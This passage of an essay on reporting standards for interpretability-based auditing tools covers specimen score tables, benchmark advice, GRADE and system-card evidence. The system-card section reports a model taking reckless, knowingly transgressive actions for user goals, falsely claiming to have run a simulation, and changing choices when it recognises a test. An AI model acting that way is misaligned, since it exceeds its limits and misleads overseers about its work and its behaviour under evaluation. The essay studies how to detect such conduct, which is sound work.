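| 4 | Documents | 82 | 66 | 46 | +16 |
| 5 | Transcripts | 56 | 48 | 40 | +8 |
| 6 | Transcripts | 48 | 58 | 42 | −10 |
| 7 | Transcripts | 48 | 44 | 28 | +4 |
| 8 | Transcripts | 44 | 50 | 38 | −6 |
| 9 | Distilled | 26 | 44 | 36 | −18 |
| 10 | Distilled | 24 | 26 | 28 | −2 |
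| 11 | Distilled | 24 | 38 | 32 | −14 |
| 12 | Distilled | 22 | 28 | 24 | −6 |

Each difference in the last column has a standard error of about 5 points. Tau is 14 points over all targets and 6.5 points within types.

| Targets | A's lead over prompting | 95% confidence interval | Prediction interval for a new target | A's lead over plain chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 20 | 11 to 29 | 2 to 38 | 41 |
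| Transcripts | −1 | −10 to 8 | −19 to 17 | 12 |
| Distilled | −10 | −19 to −1 | −28 to 8 | −6 |
| All, equal weights | 3 | −7 to 13 | −30 to 36 | 16 |
| All, weights fixed in advance | −4 | −11 to 2 | | 4 |

A did worse than plain chat on all four distilled targets. The average difference was −6 points, with a confidence interval from −13 to 1.

**Other rules.**

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | A 53, prompting 50, chat 37 |
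| Weights fixed in advance | Prompting 42, A 38, chat 34 |
| Targets won, A against prompting | 6 each |
| Score on the worst type | Prompting 34, chat 30, A 24 |
| Largest regret on any type (lower is better) | A 10, prompting 20, chat 41 |

A's lead in the summary was significant only because the interval was calculated assuming that the true lead was the same on every target. If the lead can vary between targets, the interval includes zero. A's advantage comes almost entirely from document-trained targets, which made up a third of the test but only a tenth of the intended work. Another laboratory could still reasonably choose A if it works with more of these targets. A has the higher average when they exceed 26 per cent of the work and the other two types keep their ratio of one to two.

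Each item protects against a particular mistake:

| Item | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Every method's score on every target | Overlooking losses that gains elsewhere cancel out |
| Intended use and weights, fixed before testing | Choosing weights that make a favoured method win |
| Equal tuning budgets | Crediting a method for its developers' extra effort |
| A strong black-box baseline | Crediting access to activations for what a better prompt would find |
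| Paired differences with intervals | Mistaking noise for a lead, or missing a real lead because targets differ in difficulty |
| Tau and a prediction interval | Treating confidence about the average as confidence about the next target |
| Results by type of target | Using a tool on the kind of target where it fails |
| Settings where the tool does worse than no tool | Assuming that a weak tool can at least do no harm |
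| The ranking under other reasonable rules | Mistaking an effect of the averaging formula for a difference between methods |

The laboratory should deposit a dated copy of its plan somewhere public before testing, so that others can check it wasn't changed afterwards.

### Recommendations from benchmark designers

Sheshadri and colleagues ask for tests on targets from many training configurations. They warn that a benchmark with only one configuration risks "building false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets". They follow part of the list above by publishing every tool's results on every target in an appendix.

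Szablewski and colleagues want designers to vary the training objective, the data and the base model, and not to treat any single target's result as meaningful by itself. They also want designers to compare targets that show the behaviour equally strongly, and to report that strength "as a minimum standard".

To match the models, the researchers tuned the learning rate and the amount of training data, which brought most versions within 6 percentage points of a reference version. They also checked that the behaviour rarely appeared in reply to unrelated prompts. They then gave an AI investigator samples of each model's ordinary replies. For some models trained on documents about submarines, the investigator could often guess the behaviour from these samples alone, so the researchers left that group out of the main results. Including it would have given white-box tools credit for finding behaviour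 that ordinary replies often revealed.

These results suggest that reports should also state what each method could access. Activation oracles' scores for the Italian-food behaviour differed greatly between training methods when the oracles compared a target with its original model, but were roughly constant when they read the target alone. An outside auditor who doesn't have the original model needs the scores from the target alone.

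### Penalising rankings that depend on the method

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, make a related argument about medical images. They rank target models, not interpretability methods, by how little their saliency maps change during fine-tuning. They compared three classifiers on 2,430 chest X-rays that all three classified correctly at both stages of training. The score is the overlap between the regions highlighted at the two stages, and LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are two ways of producing the maps:

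| Classifier | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.71 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.45 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable by one method and DenseNet201 by the other. A manufacturer could publish only the column that suits its product. Elangovan and Ting therefore want papers to use at least two methods with different mathematical foundations. They want regulators to require that manufacturers name their method before certification and validate the product again if they change it. They also propose that leaderboards penalise models whose scores vary between methods, using

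variance = (1/number of methods) × Σ (score under each method − model's mean score)²

The aim is sound, but this formula doesn't measure whether a ranking depends on the method. ResNet50V2 has the largest variance of the three because its score falls, yet it comes last under both methods. It would be better to look at the difference between two models, which shows a reversal directly. InceptionV3 leads DenseNet201 by 0.078 under LayerCAM and trails it by 0.047 under Grad-CAM++.

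The proposal also doesn't specify how large the penalty should be, and the size can change which model ranks first. If a leaderboard subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from each mean, InceptionV3 ranks first when the multiple is below about 0.25, and DenseNet201 ranks first when it is higher.

Elangovan and Ting consider the objection that we should expect different methods to disagree because they measure different things. They reply that this is why a result from one method can't support a general claim about stability. The same reasoning applies to a comparison of interpretability tools on one type of target, which can support a claim about that type as long as the claim is explicitly limited to it.

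### Tiers of evidence

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes grading each method on five tiers instead of giving it one score. It calls the system TRUST and provides a standard form, the TRUST Card, for recording the evidence.

| Tier | What a method needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | The model being explained predicts well, the explanation matches how it works, and the explanation is useful for a stated task and audience |
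| 2. Expert review | Independent experts or established knowledge support the findings, and the review is manageable at scale |
| 3. Shared meaning | Small changes to the input leave the explanation much the same, and different users understand it in the same way |
| 4. Transfer | The method works on at least dozens of diverse tasks, including some with known answers, and its developers state where it applies |
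| 5. New tests | The findings suggest an intervention or experiment, and the outcome confirms them |

Several of these requirements address the weaknesses of averages. Tier 1 requires worst-case error and results for important subgroups as well as average accuracy. For tier 2, Sanchez and Yu recommend that experts judge findings without knowing which are real and which are decoys, because a plausible explanation can easily persuade people.

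The paper applies the system to four methods. Iterative random forests, which look for combinations of factors such as genes that act together, get the top grade, "Robust", on tiers 1, 3 and 5. In a study of heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions that the method suggested. The grade on tier 4 is only "Partial", because the method has been tested in three biological studies, far fewer than the dozens required. Two methods for explaining language models get no grade above "Partial".

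A method called generative causal testing predicts which ideas activate a region of the brain, then tests the prediction by having volunteers in a scanner listen to or read specially written stories. It is graded "Robust" on tier 5 but only "Partial" on the other four. A method can therefore do better on a later tier than on the earlier ones, and converting the grades to points and averaging them would also hide this.

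The grades need some caution. Yu helped develop all four methods, and iterative random forests, which received the highest grade, inspired the grading system. Sanchez and Yu also give no numerical boundary between "Partial" and "Robust", so another reviewer might grade differently. Even so, tier 5 requires a prediction about a case whose answer nobody knew beforehand, which an ordinary benchmark doesn't provide.

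### How medicine marks down inconsistent evidence

Many medical reviewers use the GRADE system (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to express how far they trust an average. They rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision or publication bias.

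Inconsistency means unexplained differences in results between studies. According to *Assessment of the strength of recommendation and quality of evidence*, it lowers the certainty rating by one or two levels, depending on how large it is. Reviewers look at how widely the estimates vary, whether their confidence intervals overlap and whether subgroups explain the differences. Inconsistency is a common reason for lower ratings. *Improving Rehabilitation Research to Optimize Care and Outcomes* reports that reviewers consistently lowered certainty for it in a series of reviews of back-pain treatment for the World Health Organization.

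Whether studies agree on the direction of an effect can matter more than I-squared. *Head-to-Head Comparison of Muscle Energy Technique and Joint Mobilization*, a review of treatments for neck pain, lowered its rating of the evidence by two levels where studies pointed in opposite directions without explanation, but by only one where I-squared was above 90 per cent and the studies agreed on which treatment was better.

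Other reviewers rely more on cut-offs, which differ between reviews. *Effects of Aerobic Exercise on Endogenous Estrogens and Body Composition* generally lowers the rating by one level when an unexplained I-squared reaches 50 per cent, while *Effects of Mind–Body Exercise on Bone Health in Perimenopausal Women* does so above 25 per cent. An I-squared of 40 per cent would therefore lower the rating only in the second review. Because I-squared also rises with the precision of the studies, interpretability researchers should copy the attention to the direction of effects rather than the cut-offs.

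Under GRADE, A's 3-point average lead in the specimen would get a poor rating. The leads run in opposite directions, so without an explanation the rating would fall from high to low. It would fall again, to very low, for indirectness, because targets built for testing differ from the models the laboratory wants to audit. But the laboratory named its three types in advance, and they explain most of the variation. The claim that A is better on document-trained targets would therefore lose little or nothing for inconsistency, and readers could see that it is more trustworthy than the broader claim.

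### What system cards report

When developers release a model, they publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The examples here all come from Anthropic, which publishes unusually detailed interpretability evidence, so they may not be typical of the industry.

In the executive summary of its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". The sentence gives no error rate for the analyses.

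Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes its procedure in more detail. An AI investigator used a natural-language autoencoder to look for differences between the model's internal states and what the model wrote. The investigator examined transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed them. The card lists ten patterns, such as knowingly making something up. Anthropic concluded that none of them indicated significant misalignment.

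The card discloses that the tool was an early version, calls its cases examples, and cites the paper that introduced the technique. But the section doesn't say which models or behaviours anyone had validated the tool on, how often it is wrong, or what the investigator would have found without it. For its behavioural tests, the same card reports 95 per cent intervals based on about 4,100 investigations per model.

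This gap matters because natural-language autoencoders had helped on model organisms but not on the natural behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues tested. One of the card's examples shows how a baseline would help. The model claimed to have run a simulation in a session where it couldn't run code. The autoencoder's descriptions included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session", but a careful reader of the transcript could have worked that out too. The tool may add evidence that the model knew it hadn't run the simulation. A fair test would apply the same tool to sessions in which the model did run the code.

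According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2 used a judge model to score white-box findings for signs that a model had recognised a test and changed a choice because of it. The judge found such signs in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that the card's wording and incomplete results leave the prevalence unclear, and that the card hardly estimates how the awareness changes behaviour.

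Without error rates, it is also hard to tell how much of that increase is real. Suppose the true rate is 26 per cent for both models and the procedure catches 80 per cent of true cases. If the false-alarm rate were 30 per cent for one model and 20 per cent for the other, the procedure would report measured rates of 43 and 36 per cent. These error rates are invented, but nobody can rule out that different false-alarm rates explain the increase until developers publish the real ones.

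A system card could cover most of this in a short paragraph next to each interpretability finding. The paragraph would name the models and behaviours the tool was validated on, give its hit and false-alarm rates there, report what the same investigator found from transcripts alone, and describe how the new model differs from the validation models. In a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use), it should also identify the step that depends on the tool. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview already has a suitable structure, since it sets out specific pathways to harm before presenting the evidence. Outside groups could then check these statements. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for instance, assesses system cards from several developers for transparency and verifiability.

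### The case against heavier reporting

The most obvious objection is the resources required. AuditBench's 13 configurations, 56 targets and 16 runs per target add up to 11,648 audits, more than most academic groups can run. Szablewski and colleagues ran three of their four techniques on only a selection of distilled models because they lacked the computing power for the rest.

Much of the list takes little work, however. Any study that reports an average already has the score table and can calculate tau from it in seconds. Varied targets take many more resources to make, but researchers can share them. Both groups have released their models, and Sheshadri and colleagues have also released versions of their targets based on a second model, Qwen 3 14B. Distillation can produce hard targets with fewer resources. Activation oracles succeeded 6.0 per cent of the time on models distilled from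 teachers that had received DPO after ordinary training, compared with 10.8 per cent on models that learned the behaviour during the original DPO stage. The latter models took far more resources to make. The resources spent on evidence should also depend on the stakes, since a paper introducing an idea needs less evidence than a developer relying on a tool to approve a release.

Many studies have too few settings to estimate variation. With three targets, tau is so uncertain that reporting it could mislead readers more than leaving it out. Such a study should list the lead on each target and make no claim about other kinds of target, rather than report an average as though the variation were zero.

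Reporting more detail also gives authors more results to choose from. Someone whose method loses overall can search for a subgroup in which it wins, or for an aggregation rule that puts it first. In the specimen, A wins under two rules and ties under another. Authors can guard against this by naming the main analysis, the types and the alternative rules in advance, reporting all of them, and labeling any later discovery as exploratory. Authors who report only an average can be just as selective, but readers can't see whether they were.

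The strongest objection to reporting full results is that a single number drives progress by giving developers a shared goal and making improvement easy to recognise. With a page of tables, everybody can claim success at something. Allouah and Duchi also showed that detailed feedback on every submission can help developers overfit a benchmark. A leaderboard could therefore show one number from day to day and publish full results only occasionally, on targets that developers haven't seen.

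That number should answer the user's question. For the specimen, it would be the lead under the weights fixed in advance, with a warning about harm:

> On the mix of targets we expect to audit, tool A scores 4 points lower than prompting (95% confidence interval −11 to 2). It may do worse than plain chat on distilled targets.

This is shorter than the original summary and would lead to a better decision.

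A small study can fit the essentials into a paragraph. This invented example has three targets:

> We want a tool for checking fine-tuned models before release. We gave Tool A and our best prompting method 20 tuning trials each, then compared them on three versions of one base model, all fine-tuned on transcripts. Tool A scored 14 and 9 points higher than prompting on the first two versions and 6 points lower on the third, with a 95 per cent interval of about ±10 points on each difference. On the third version, Tool A also did worse than plain chat. We didn't test other base models or types of training, so we don't know whether Tool A would help with them.
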